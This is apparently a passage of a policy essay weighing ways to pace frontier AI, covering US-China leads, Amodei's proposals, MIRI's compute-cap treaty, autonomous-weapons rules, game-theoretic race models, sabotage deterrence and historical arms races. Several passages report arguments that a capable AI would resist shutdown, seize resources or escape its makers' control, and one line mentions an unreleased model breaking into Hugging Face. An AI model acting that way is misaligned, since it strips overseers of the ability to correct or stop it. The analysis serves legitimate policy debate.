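The American lead over China is shorter than the year or two Amodei hopes to gain. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) reports that he puts it at rarely more than six to 12 months. Suppose American companies would reach some dangerous level of capability in January 2028 and Chinese companies in August 2028. The Americans could then wait only seven months before China got there first. To gain more time, Amodei must either lengthen the lead or persuade China to slow down too, and he proposes to try both. To lengthen the lead, he wants controls on chips, protection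 against theft, and measures against distillation, which means training one model on another's outputs. He also proposes four levels of agreement with China, from a ban on AI-assisted biological weapons to a full pause, according to The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI's speed?*. But China has less reason to sign an agreement with a country that is trying to widen its lead.

The United States may have more room to slow down than these numbers imply. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that China is six to seven months behind but would be 13 to 14 months behind if its laboratories could not follow American ones. If American companies held back finished models for six months, Chinese companies would wait about six months longer to learn from them. Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, argues that the more important lead is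 in computing power, of which the United States has about nine times as much as China. That lead would let it run more AI researchers and, if needed, more AI workers for the armed forces.

Both arguments depend on export controls and on keeping secrets. Holding back releases may preserve the American lead best, but ChinaTalk does not count it as pacing because it doesn't slow the growth of capabilities. A company could keep building stronger models in private, and the model that broke into Hugging Face had not been released.

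Bauschard questions what a lead in AI would consist of, since a better model can't produce drones without minerals, factories, engineers and supply chains, and China might have the stronger robotics industry even while its models lag. This is a good objection to the idea that a lead of a few months in frontier models makes the difference between safety and conquest. He also says that Amodei fears AI will escape control but assumes that Chinese AI would obey Beijing. This criticism is less fair, because the passage he quotes mentions the risk that Chinese projects lose control before it considers what happens if they don't.

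In November Amodei put numbers on his proposals, calling for a law that would bar a much more capable new model from helping to build its successors for 60 to 90 days, except in safety work. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* adds that, under his plan, regulators could block the training, release or internal use of models that pose an unacceptable risk. They could also hold back models that pass certain capability thresholds without matching improvements in safety, though he does not say where the thresholds should be. Meanwhile, Anthropic delayed training its next model by at least six weeks and adopted a 14-day waiting period.

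Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, finds a 14-day wait so inadequate that he is almost speechless. He supposes that six more generations of Anthropic's models might lead to the dangerous level. Six 14-day waits would total 84 days, while the waits under the proposed law would total between 360 and 540 days, much nearer to what Amodei says he needs. The real delay would be shorter, because older models could be used to continue the research while the new one was held back.

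The proposed law would leave armies free to use any model that companies were allowed to finish. Diario TI describes it as applying to frontier companies, so it is unclear whether a defence ministry that trained its own model would have to wait.

### Banning superintelligence

Tens of thousands of people signed the October 2025 statement calling for a prohibition on superintelligence. The one-sentence statement does not specify who would enforce the ban, and armies could presumably still use anything short of superintelligence, including autonomous weapons. The signatories would lift the ban once scientists and the public were satisfied. Two members of Congress, Bernie Sanders and Greg Casar, have since proposed a bill that would make a ban permanent, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown*.

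Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, both of MIRI, make the bleakest argument for stopping in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). Engineers create a modern AI by running a training process that adjusts billions of numbers until the outputs score well, rather than by writing its behaviour line by line. Nobody can tell from those numbers what the system will pursue in a new situation. If it became far more capable than people while pursuing something even slightly different from what they wanted, it would have reason, even without hating anyone, to take resources they need and to stop them from switching it off. Engineers could not learn from the failure and try again, as they do with bridges and rockets.

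The weakest step is from "nobody can be sure what it will pursue" to "everyone dies". Training might produce systems that are good enough, or failures in weaker models might teach researchers enough to avoid the fatal one. Amodei takes this view and says people can make the risks very small with the right choices. thezvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, complains that Amodei asserts this more than he argues for it. Scher and colleagues, who work at the same institute as Yudkowsky and Soares, make a case that doesn't require certainty. They think even a 10 per cent chance of extinction is unacceptable, since regulators of nuclear power and other industries act on risks hundreds of times less likely.

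Their draft agreement would put the United States and China at the head of a coalition that other states could join. It would ban training runs that use more than 10^24 arithmetic operations (FLOP), require permission and supervision for runs between 10^22 and 10^24, and leave smaller runs unrestricted. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in January 2025, took about 4 × 10^24 operations, so companies had already exceeded the proposed limit.

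To enforce the ceiling, the coalition would have to know where the chips are. Intelligence agencies and police would look for them using sales records, electricity use, surprise inspections and whistleblowers. Nobody could keep more than the equivalent of 16 Nvidia H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, outside a monitored building. An H100 can perform roughly 10^15 operations a second, so a secret cluster of 16 running at half speed would need about four years to perform 10^24 operations.

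The most controversial part of the draft is a ban on some research. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that, as methods improve, the operations needed to train a model of a given ability fall by a factor of three each year. At that rate, a model that takes 10^24 operations today would take about 4 × 10^21 in five years (a reduction by a factor of 3^5, or 243), which is below the level at which anyone needs permission. A limit on chips alone would therefore become ineffective within a few years. To detect banned research, the coalition would interview researchers and protect whistleblowers. Scher and colleagues think this is feasible because probably only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the necessary skills.

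The draft restricts training and research but leaves existing models in use and makes exceptions for narrow applications such as self-driving cars. If the same rules applied to armies, they could keep their current systems and train software to recognise trucks, but they could not train a better general-purpose model to plan a campaign. They might also have to let foreign inspectors into military data centres. Scher and colleagues concede that verification could leak sensitive information and that the United States would give up its lead.

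A country that broke the agreement would face diplomatic pressure, then sanctions, then other measures to disrupt its project. Yudkowsky and Soares say more explicitly that governments must be willing to destroy a forbidden data centre, by air strike if nothing else works. The people who most want to stop AI would give armies a new reason to attack. If the data centre belonged to a nuclear power, an attack could start the kind of war the agreement was meant to prevent. Barnett and Scher rate the risk of war under a halt as low, which is plausible only if the threat is credible enough that nobody has to carry it out.

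### Cheating and the concentration of power

Opponents of a slowdown reply that China would not slow down too. Leavy (2026) makes this argument in *Anthropic's AI slowdown plan is a gift to China*, and Scher and colleagues partly agree, since they expect a Chinese company to catch up about six months into a pause by the United States alone. But American companies have used the same argument against many other rules. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* reports that Mark Zuckerberg told the Senate in 2018 that limits on facial recognition would put the United States behind China. That doesn't make the argument false, but it is a reason to ask each time what the United States would lose, and how soon.

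The argument about cheating is stronger. The New Indian Express points out that Amodei's model for a speed limit is SALT, the Cold War talks that capped missiles, which satellites could count. A data centre where an AI is training its successor looks the same from outside as one where it is answering users' questions, so someone has to be inside to check. MIRI's draft would send in inspectors, and Amodei would place evaluators in American companies, but neither approach works in China without China's consent. Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China* reports that researchers have begun to develop verification tools and compares the task to nuclear verification, which also took scientists and diplomats years of work. That progress is encouraging for an agreement in the 2030s, but it helps little if Amodei is right about the next six to 12 months.

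Inspectors also need the backing of an authority that can impose penalties. Amodei likens embedded evaluators to bank supervisors, but Karpf (2026), in *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, observes that bank supervisors are effective because the government can impose serious penalties. Karpf, who is not an accelerationist, wants regulation but doesn't trust the industry to supply it. He notes that Amodei's worries did not lead him to delay Anthropic's stock market flotation. The November proposal to let regulators block training runs partly addresses Karpf's objection.

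But the more power regulators have, the more accelerationists worry about who holds it. Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of the AI video startup Argil, says that Amodei writes pages about aligning AI but nothing about aligning the officials who would hold a kill switch over it. The American Conservative, like Andreessen, expects rules to protect established companies from newcomers. Amodei would exempt smaller companies, so the rules would apply to a newcomer only once it had caught up, which is also when it would start to threaten Anthropic. The magazine adds that METR, which he wants as an evaluator, is partly funded by a foundation whose co-founder now works at Anthropic and is married to its president, Amodei's sister. It also reports that Anthropic is paying another evaluator, the consultancy Accenture, $1 billion over five years. Neither arrangement shows that an evaluation is wrong, but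 a government that relied on evaluators should choose and pay them itself.

MIRI's agreement would concentrate far more power, because two governments would oversee most of the world's advanced chips and keep track of the scientists who know how to use them. Scher and colleagues answer that the alternative is worse, because if a company built a superintelligence that obeyed its owners, perhaps one to ten people would control the most powerful technology in the world. That would be worse, but it could happen only if someone had solved the problem of control, which Scher and colleagues think developers are not on track to do. Their argument is therefore most persuasive to readers who are more optimistic than they are about controlling AI.

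### The humanitarian case against autonomous weapons

A person can think superintelligence is impossible and still want to ban autonomous weapons. Christof Heyns, then the United Nations' investigator of unlawful killings, argued in a 2013 report that machines should not decide who lives and dies, because a machine cannot understand what it means to take a life and leaving the decision to one treats the victim as an object. A gunner who shells a position from 20 kilometres away also shows his victims little dignity, but he has decided to attack the people there, whereas a commander who sends an autonomous drone to search a road may never know whom it attacked. Land mines raise the same problem, and most countries have banned anti-personnel mines.

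The philosopher Robert Sparrow argued in 2007 that nobody could fairly be blamed when such a weapon kills the wrong person. Suppose that a drone hits a farmer's lorry although its programmers tested it properly and the commander chose a sensible stretch of road. None of them intended or could have foreseen this, and there is no point in punishing the drone. A state could decide in advance that the commander answers for whatever the weapon does. That would give her a reason to be careful and the farmer's family someone to sue, but it would not make her guilty of a war crime, which generally requires intent or recklessness.

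Campaigners also argue that autonomous weapons endanger civilians. The laws of war require an attacker to spare people who are surrendering and to weigh the expected harm to civilians against the military gain. Software that recognises a rifle may not recognise that the man carrying it is trying to surrender. Better AI could overcome this objection if tests in realistic conditions showed that machines made fewer such mistakes than soldiers. It would not overcome the objections about dignity and blame, because those do not depend on how well the software performs.

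In 2021 the International Committee of the Red Cross proposed rules that would leave armies some autonomous weapons. The rules would ban those that target people and those whose effects nobody can sufficiently predict, and would restrict the rest by type of target, area, duration and human supervision. Delegates in Geneva have debated such rules since 2014. A ship could keep an automatic gun that shoots down incoming missiles, but a cheap autonomous drone that targets soldiers would be illegal. MIRI's limits would hardly affect such a drone because it needs so little computing power.

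### Obedient machines

Some critics think that talk of extinction distracts people from what AI already does in war. AlgorithmWatch, a Berlin organisation that studies automated decisions, made this complaint in September 2025, and Sam Biddle made it in The Intercept on 28 September 2026. The Nation's *The Real AI Threat Is Already Here* gives the example of Lavender, a program that the Israeli army reportedly used to draw up lists of people to kill in Gaza. The harm came from people using the program as they intended, not from losing control of it. The writer Richard Seymour similarly warns that attributing goals to machines hides the human purposes they serve.

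The critics have found a gap in the case for pacing. Slower development of frontier AI would not have stopped Israel from using the Lavender targeting system in Gaza, and Amodei wants the United States and its allies to keep a military lead regardless of how they use it. But the harm in Gaza is not evidence that the risk of extinction is small, and rules that assume AI systems follow orders would not restrain a system that disobeyed.

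In survey experiments published in 2025, Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi tested whether worrying about extinction from AI makes people worry less about its immediate harms. Among more than 10,000 people in the United States and Britain, those who read about extinction became more worried about it but no less worried about immediate harms such as bias and false information. The experiments were not about war. They also measured the concern of individual readers, and a legislature that has time for only one AI bill may still have to choose which risks to address.

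## Mathematical and strategic models of an AI race

Advocates of speed and of restraint both rely on predictions about rivals, for example that China would not wait, that a lead gives time for safety work, or that an agreement would collapse. Game theorists examine such predictions by writing down what each side wants and can do, then working out what each would choose. Their models can show which conclusions follow from which assumptions, but not how dangerous AI is or what China intends.

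### Two teams and a finish line

The best-known model comes from Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*. Several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each has a capability *c*, which sums up its skill and resources, and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (total safety). Precautions slow a team down, so

score = c − s,

and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*. The losers' precautions make no difference, because they never finish.

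A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0, whoever causes it. It values a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is enmity, the model's measure of the team's attitude toward its rivals. A team with an enmity of 0 doesn't mind who wins, while one with an enmity of 1 thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. Armstrong and his co-authors leave out enmities above 1, which would describe teams that prefer a disaster to a rival's victory.

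Suppose there are two teams, each knows the other's capability, and the leader is ahead by *d*. If the leader chooses safety *s*, the laggard can overtake only by dropping its own safety just below *s* − *d*. It would then win with an AI that works with a probability of almost *s* − *d*, and that is also what the gamble is worth to it. If it lets the leader win instead, the leader's AI works with probability *s* and the laggard gets *s*(1 − *e*). The laggard therefore declines to overtake as long as

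s(1 − e) ≥ s − d, which simplifies to s ≤ d/e.

The leader wants to be as safe as possible without losing the race, so it chooses a safety level of *d*/*e*, capped at 1.

A lead of 0.2 equals two months if full precautions would take a team ten months. With that lead and the same technology, the chance of disaster varies with enmity. At an enmity of 1, the leader's safety is 0.2 and the chance of disaster is 80 per cent. At 0.5, its safety is 0.4 and the chance is 60 per cent. At 0.2, the leader can take every precaution and the chance is zero.

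In the middle case, the leader can't simply be more careful, because the laggard would then cut corners and win. When the leader's safety is 0.4, the laggard gets 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2 by holding back and at most 0.2 by overtaking. If the leader raised its safety to 0.6, the laggard would get 0.3 by holding back but almost 0.4 by overtaking.

In this model, a lead gives a country time for safety, as Leopold Aschenbrenner argues, but the benefit depends on the ratio of the lead to the enmity. At an enmity of 0.5, doubling the lead from 0.2 to 0.4 cuts the chance of disaster from 60 to 20 per cent. Halving the enmity while keeping the lead at 0.2 has the same effect. Armstrong and colleagues suggest reducing enmity by building trust, sharing discoveries and merging projects.

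In the model, every team has the same enmity, but the inequality above contains only the laggard's. If the United States is ahead, the inequality therefore depends on how much China fears an American victory, not on how much the United States fears a Chinese one. An American strategist who promises to use AI to dominate China would increase that fear and make the American project more dangerous, even if the promise helps fund a longer lead.

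### Information and luck

Armstrong and his co-authors also compare races in which the teams know different amounts. They draw each team's capability at random between 0 and a maximum, µ. When µ is large, skill usually decides the race and cutting corners gains little. With an enmity of 1 and µ = 2, their formulas give these chances of disaster:

| What each team knows | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
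| No team's capability, including its own | 0% | 60% |
| Only its own capability | 33% | 67% |
| Every team's capability | 42% | 67% |

A team that doesn't know any team's capability, including its own, can't tell whether cutting corners on safety would change the result, so it has less reason to take the risk. A team that knows only its own capability takes risks if it is weak, but weak teams seldom win. When everyone's capability is public, even a strong leader must cut corners if it has a close rival.

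In this model, it is always safest for teams to know neither their own capability nor anyone else's, but which of the other two cases is safer can change. With two teams, an enmity of 0.5 and µ = 0.5, the chance of disaster is 78 per cent if each team knows only its own capability and 67 per cent if each knows both teams' capabilities.

Extra teams usually make the race more dangerous, which counts against the e/acc founders' hope that many competing developers would be safer than a few. The one exception is when skill matters a great deal and each team knows only its own capability. Extra teams can then lower the risk, because the winner is more likely to be a strong team that took precautions.

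In this race the state with the higher score always wins. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) adds luck through a number *m*, called decisiveness. A state with a score 0.2 above its rival's wins 55 per cent of the time when *m* is 1 and 77 per cent when *m* is 6. As *m* grows without limit, the race becomes the one Armstrong and his co-authors described.

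More decisive races are usually more dangerous, because sacrificing a little safety is more likely to bring victory. Decisiveness also determines whether states are safer knowing each other's capabilities. If luck matters a lot, this knowledge makes the race safer, because states that are far apart cut fewer corners. If small leads decide the race, it is more dangerous than secrecy, because states that find they are close cut more. In one case that Emery-Xu and colleagues work through, public knowledge becomes more dangerous than secrecy at a decisiveness (*m*) of 6.

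They expect decisiveness to be high when a new technology improves on an existing one and low when nobody knows which route will work. Frontier AI could fit either case. If the next advance comes from running known methods on more chips, publishing exactly who is ahead may do harm, but if it needs a new idea, openness is probably safer. This matters for pacing, whose supporters want outsiders to see what the laboratories are doing.

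The race becomes even more dangerous if the eventual loser can also cause a disaster, for example by testing an unsafe system before the winner finishes. Each state then bears the full burden of its own precautions but shares the benefit with its rival, so both take fewer.

### When safety work and rules backfire

Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022) find in *Safety Not Guaranteed* that better safety technology can do harm, because people take more risks with a technology they consider safer. In their model, two states can deploy a new technology immediately or wait until they understand it better.

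Suppose two armies each have an AI system that could launch a counterattack without human approval, and each system would have a 20 per cent chance of starting a war by mistake. Neither army dares to switch its system on, so the risk is zero. Engineers then cut the chance to 10 per cent, and both armies decide this is low enough and switch their systems on. The chance that at least one system starts a war is now 1 − 0.9², or 19 per cent. If the engineers had reached 1 per cent before either army deployed its system, the combined chance would have been about 2 per cent.

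The example weakens the argument that a state can race safely as long as it also spends more on safety. It doesn't show that safety research is harmful, because the effect of the research depends on what it makes people willing to do. An army that would have deployed the system anyway is better off with the safer version.

*Safety Not Guaranteed* also finds that a lead isn't always protective. A laggard that is far behind or only moderately hostile waits, but a very hostile one that is fairly close behind may gamble on a technology it barely understands. It would behave more safely if it caught up. Armstrong and his co-authors get the opposite result for a close race because the teams in their model don't gain understanding as they advance. *Safety Not Guaranteed* implies that American export controls might be dangerous if they kept a hostile China just behind, but it doesn't specify how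 many months behind that would be.

A leader could also offer its rival something in return for staying out of the race. In *The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022), the laggard gives up one kind of technology and the leader shares other discoveries. When the prize is large, this works only if the gap between them is neither too small nor too large, presumably because the leader needs enough of a lead to have discoveries worth sharing but has little reason to bargain if it is far ahead.

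Han, Pereira and colleagues (2019), in *To regulate or not*, ask when rules for developers are beneficial. Their simulated developers either follow safety procedures or ignore them, and tend to copy those who are doing better. A developer that ignores the procedures moves *k* times as fast, but with probability *p* it suffers a setback and loses all its winnings.

When the prize is large and close, two careful developers share it, and each one's gain per round can be set at 1. Two careless developers also share it and finish sooner, but they keep their winnings only with probability 1 − *p*, so each gains *k*(1 − *p*). Careful development is therefore better for the group when

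p > 1 − 1/k.

That does not mean developers will choose it. A careful developer gains 1 against a careful rival and nothing against a careless one, for a total of 1. A careless developer gains 2*k*(1 − *p*) against a careful rival, because it takes the whole prize, and *k*(1 − *p*) against a careless one, for a total of 3*k*(1 − *p*). Carefulness spreads only when its total is larger, which requires

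p > 1 − 1/(3k).

If cutting corners makes a developer 1.5 times as fast, the two thresholds for the risk of a setback are 33 and 78 per cent. Above 78 per cent, developers are careful without a rule. Between the thresholds, they cut corners although all would be better off if nobody did, so a rule against this helps. Below 33 per cent, a rule slows them down and leaves them worse off.

The last result counts only the developers' gains and losses, which limits how far it supports unrestricted acceleration. At a risk of 20 per cent, carelessness gives each developer an expected payoff of 1.5 × 0.8 = 1.2 instead of 1. That is a sensible gamble if the setback is a failed product, but an escaped engineered virus would also harm people outside the race, who never agreed to the gamble. Han and colleagues report that their results hold when the racers share the setback, but this does not cover harm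 to everybody else.

In a long race, the income from each step matters more than the distant prize, and careful developers usually do better. Developers can also be too careful, and Han and his co-authors recommend that governments encourage risk-taking when that happens. *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* (2020) models developers who are connected in networks and differ in influence, and there too the best behaviour for the group depends on how long the race lasts. A government that wants to apply these results must therefore know roughly when the race will end, which is one of the questions AI experts disagree about most.

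*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) replaced the simulated developers with 338 people, who played a similar game in pairs. In each round, a player chose safe development, which moved them one step forward, or unsafe development, which moved them one and a half steps and paid more. Unsafe choices also raised the player's own risk of a setback, to a maximum of 10, 60 or 90 per cent. The race lasted at least five rounds and then had a 20 per cent chance of ending after each further round.

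The data did not support the researchers' predictions that people would play more safely when the maximum risk was 90 per cent than when it was 60 per cent, or that a person's general appetite for risk would matter. Other things equal, the odds of a player choosing unsafe development were about 1.8 times as high if the opponent had chosen it on their last move. Players who had fallen behind also tended to choose it more often, though this result was statistically significant in only one of the two fullest analyses.

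This fits the idea that fear of losing drives people to cut corners. But Fernández Domingos and Han looked for these patterns only after their main predictions had failed, so another experiment should test them. Everyone in the study was in a race, so the study can't show that racing makes people less careful than working alone. *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026) finds that language models playing the same game follow more extreme policies than people do, which makes them poor substitutes for human players.

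### The Manhattan Trap

Many people who favour a race describe it as a prisoner's dilemma. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, set out this view with example payoffs before arguing against it. Each state gets 3 if neither races and 2 if both do. If only one races, it gets 4 and its rival gets 0. Racing is then the better choice whatever the rival does, since 4 beats 3 and 2 beats 0, so both states race and get 2 instead of 3.

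Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum think these numbers understate the danger of racing and overstate the value of winning. They accept that racing may make sense against an opponent who is certain to race, but they doubt that any opponent is certain to, and a state's own behaviour affects what its opponent does.

In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) accept two assumptions behind the case for racing to superintelligence: that it would give the first state to build it a decisive military advantage, and that states are rational, well informed and concerned above all with survival. They argue that if both assumptions are true, a race defeats its own purpose.

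The first risk they discuss is war. If an American superintelligence could disable China's nuclear weapons, China would have reason to attack the project before it was finished. It might use a cyberattack or conventional missiles and hope to keep the war limited. China would have no such reason if it did not understand what was at stake, but then it would not be racing. The United States could try to hide the project, but the enormous data centres would be hard to conceal. China might also hold off because it expected to win, but then the race would be so close that the United States would have no time to spare for safety. Better security could stop China from keeping up through espionage, but it would also give China more reason to attack.

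A state that avoided war could still lose control of its AI. An AI able to defeat the armies of great powers would threaten its makers too if it stopped obeying them. Katzke and Futerman add that AI could give a state a decisive advantage only if the technology improved very suddenly, since slower progress would give rivals time to catch up or intervene. Sudden improvement would also leave researchers very little time to develop new methods of control.

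If the makers of the AI kept control of it, the few people in charge would find it much easier to stage a coup. Winning a race meant to protect democracy might then end democracy in the United States. This risk is a good reason for voters to oppose a race, but it may not deter a president who expects to be in charge.

Katzke and Futerman conclude that the states are in a trust dilemma, in which each prefers to hold back if it expects the other to do the same. In their example, each state gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. A state that races alone gets 2, and one that holds back alone gets 0. If *p* is the probability that the rival holds back, restraint is the better choice when

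10p > 2p + (1 − p), or p > 1/9.

A state would need to be only about 11 per cent sure of its rival, so inspections that are far from perfect could be enough.

But this result depends heavily on the payoff of 2 for winning alone. If a state valued winning alone at 9.5, it would have to be 67 per cent sure, and at anything above 10 the trust dilemma would become a prisoner's dilemma, in which no amount of trust helps. The disagreement is therefore about how good winning alone would be, given the chance of war, loss of control or a coup. Someone who thinks those dangers are small will not accept a payoff as low as 2.

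Katzke and Futerman give an example in which racing looks rational. The United States thinks there is a 10 per cent chance of losing control of its own superintelligence, and a 20 per cent chance that China will build one if it does not. It considers the two outcomes equally bad, so it builds. In the model by Armstrong and his co-authors, treating defeat as equal to extinction amounts to an enmity of 1, the most dangerous value possible. Inspections that reduced the chance of a Chinese project to 5 per cent would reverse the decision. So would a different attitude to defeat, like that of the physicist Arthur Compton, who said of the first atomic test that it would be "better to accept the slavery of the Nazis" than to risk the end of mankind.

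Inspectors must see enough to catch cheating without learning military secrets. Katzke and Futerman expect this to be easier for superintelligence than for AI in general, because a project to build it would look different from civilian AI and the rest of the economy would not yet depend on it. As of 2026, this is the weakest part of their argument, because the companies closest to building superintelligence also sell models to businesses and armies, and they use many of the same chips for both.

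### Deterrence by sabotage

Katzke and Futerman see the threat of an attack on data centres as a reason not to race. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Center for AI Safety director Dan Hendrycks, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, who founded the data company Scale AI, want to use the same threat to keep the peace. They call the arrangement Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction.

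Hendrycks and colleagues argue that a state which tries to dominate others through AI endangers them either way. If it keeps control of a superintelligence, it can subdue them, and if it loses control, everyone is in danger. They therefore expect the other states to sabotage the project before it is finished. These states might first secretly corrupt a training run and, if that failed, damage the data centre. A government that expects sabotage has little to gain from a bid for dominance. Hendrycks and colleagues think the leading AI powers are already in this situation, because data centres are easy to attack.

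To keep the arrangement stable, they want states to announce in advance how they would escalate, place data centres far from cities and let rivals see some of what happens inside. They want AI development to continue, and they advise states to adopt AI weapons, introduce AI carefully into military command, make their own chips and keep the most dangerous capabilities from terrorists. Their position is a form of acceleration under rules, with rivals using force to uphold the most important one.

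Deterrence by sabotage requires a government to act on a forecast of what an AI project will become, whereas nuclear deterrence relies on retaliation after an unmistakable attack. The government would have to know what a rival's data centre was about to produce, which is as hard to see from outside as cheating on a slowdown. Barnett and Scher point out that security would have to be strong enough to keep terrorists from stealing a model, but weak enough for a foreign government to watch the project and disrupt it. A company that improved its security for good reasons could make the deterrent fail.

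Monitoring one another may also make the race more dangerous. If Emery-Xu and his co-authors are right, rivals in a decisive race will cut more corners on safety when they learn that they are nearly level. Fear of sabotage would have to outweigh that temptation.

States also need a red line, which Barnett and Scher say should be clear, monitorable and tied to something the deterring state wants to prevent. They suggest drawing it at the training of a model with a certain level of hacking ability. But the same ability helps companies find faults in their own software, and developers reach it gradually. A government could stop just below the line, improve its testing or its chips, and then cross it in a few weeks. If rivals set the line low enough to prevent this, they would have to threaten ordinary commercial projects, and the threat would be hard to believe.

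The most serious objection is that sabotage could start the war it is supposed to prevent. Barnett and Scher observe that states have usually sabotaged each other during wars, and that destroying data centres would be a dramatic escalation between the United States and China. One success would not be enough, because the victim could rebuild. Suppose each act of sabotage had a 5 per cent chance of leading to war and a rival had to act twice a year for ten years. If the risks were independent, the chance of war would be 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64 per cent.

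Hendrycks and his co-authors could reply that a credible threat would not have to be carried out 20 times, which is true of any deterrent that works. But deterrence works only if both sides agree on what each can see and which actions would trigger an attack, and a government that misjudges either will not realise its mistake until the attack.

### What the models assume

Nearly all of these models have two players, or a few identical ones, and treat each as a single decision-maker. An American president, a laboratory's chief executive and its investors may want different things, and none of them can choose a national safety level alone. This simplification matters most for acceleration with rules. Its supporters want "the United States" to use a lead for safety, but if three American companies are within weeks of each other, each has almost no lead over its closest competitor, however far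 behind China may be. Supporters of pacing draw the same conclusion when they ask for a rule that binds all the companies at once.

Most of the models also assume a finish line that only one side can cross first. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum point out that nobody speaks of a race for gross domestic product, because no level of it ends the contest. If AI is more like that, a state that falls behind can catch up and defeat is less frightening, which lowers enmity and makes everyone safer. Both the case for racing to superintelligence and deterrence by sabotage depend on a finish line. The assumption fits ordinary military AI badly. An army that fields a better drone may face a copy six months later, and the models mostly leave out that kind of competition.

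In the simplest models, everyone also agrees on the size of the risk. In the model by Armstrong and his co-authors, teams know exactly how safe they are, whereas real developers have to estimate this and can be wrong. If five companies make independent estimates, the company that most underestimates the danger is the most likely to go ahead. Unrestricted accelerationists put the chance of a shared disaster near zero, and at that probability the main reason for precautions disappears. A negotiated halt depends on Washington and Beijing both believing that the danger is large. If only one of them believes it, that government faces a trust dilemma while the other faces a prisoner's dilemma and will race whatever the first one promises.

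## What past arms races and weapons bans show

Models can show what a rival with certain aims would do, but people who argue about AI also appeal to what rivals have done, and both sides can point to real cases. Those who want faster development commonly say that a rival will build whatever their own side gives up, and that bans on useful weapons fail. Those who want restraint answer that governments have raced against rivals who were hardly trying, and that several bans have held.

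### The German bomb

Many of the scientists who pressed the United States to build an atomic bomb feared that Germany would get one first. In June 1942 the physicist Arthur Compton warned that if the Germans knew what the Americans knew, they could drop atomic bombs in 1943, a year before American bombs were due. He had no intelligence about the German programme, so he assumed that German physicists were as capable as American ones, which was sensible at the time.

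That same month Hitler decided against a crash programme. Haydn Belfield and Christian Ruhl explain in *Why policy makers should beware claims of new 'arms races'* (Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, 2022) that his advisers expected a bomb to take three or four years, too long to affect the war. Germany also needed the workers and materials for other weapons.

By the end of 1943 British intelligence had concluded that the German bomb project was making no real progress. General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project, the American bomb programme, replied that he could not accept this as final while there were definite possibilities that it was wrong. He wanted proof that something did not exist, which spies can rarely supply. In November 1944 the scientific head of Alsos, a mission that inspected captured German laboratories, found that Germany had no bomb and was unlikely to get one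 soon, according to the Nuclear Museum's *The Race for the Bomb*. Joseph Rotblat was the only scientist to leave the Los Alamos laboratory when the original reason for the work disappeared. The United States later used the bomb against Japan, which had no serious nuclear programme.

Belfield and Ruhl think the scientists were right to start in 1942, but that better intelligence could have spared the United States a project that took 0.4 per cent of its economic output in 1944, hastened the arrival of nuclear weapons and gave the Soviet Union secrets to steal. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) adds that the mistaken belief in a race made the project's leaders more willing to take risks, including a small risk that the first test would ignite the atmosphere. But Germany had surrendered two months before that test, so fear of a German bomb can't have been the reason for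 going ahead with it. By then the project had other purposes, as a government's AI project might if its rival turned out to be far behind.

Germany's decision gives less support to the case for restraint, because its experts also thought that nobody else was likely to build a bomb in time, and they were wrong. Germany escaped the consequences of that mistake only because it surrendered before the first bomb was ready.

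### The missile gap

In August 1957 the Soviet Union tested an intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM), and that autumn it launched the first satellites. In December American intelligence agencies estimated that it could have 500 operational ICBMs by some point between mid-1960 and mid-1961, according to the CIA's *History of the 'Missile Gap'* (1970). Nikita Khrushchev, the Soviet leader, announced in 1959 that his country was mass-producing them. A CIA paper that June accepted this as fact, as Parkinson and Potter (1975), in *Closing the Missile Gap*, report. By February 1960 the agencies had lowered their forecast, but it was still much too high:

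| Soviet ICBM launchers | Mid-1960 | Mid-1961 | Mid-1962 | Mid-1963 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Actual number | 4 | 4 | 38 | 91 |
| Agencies' forecast | 35 | 140–200 | 250–350 | 350–450 |
| Air Force's forecast | 35 | 185 | 385 | 640 |

In 1961, the United States had about forty ICBMs and the Soviet Union had four launchers. John Kennedy had made a supposed Soviet lead in missiles an issue in the 1960 election, while newspapers credited the Soviet Union with hundreds of launchers, as an intelligence officer recalled in *Reflections on the Soviet Strategic Missile Threat of 1960*.

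The analysts knew that the first Soviet ICBM worked, so they expected the Soviet Union to deploy it widely. But it was cumbersome and could not stay fueled for long, and in about 1958 Soviet leaders apparently decided to build only a few and wait for a better design. American spy planes had photographed only part of the country, and the analysts did not treat the lack of evidence for launch sites as evidence that there were none. But one of them, Roland Inlow, calculated that a force of 500 missiles would have needed up to half a million construction workers, who would have been hard to hide.

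Some forecasts also suited the people who made them. In an August 1960 estimate, the Air Force predicted 700 Soviet launchers by mid-1963, while the Army and Navy predicted 200. Parkinson and Potter say the estimate's 36 dissenting footnotes served the short-term interests of the individual services. An American AI company that warns of Chinese progress while asking for lighter rules also stands to gain from its own warning.

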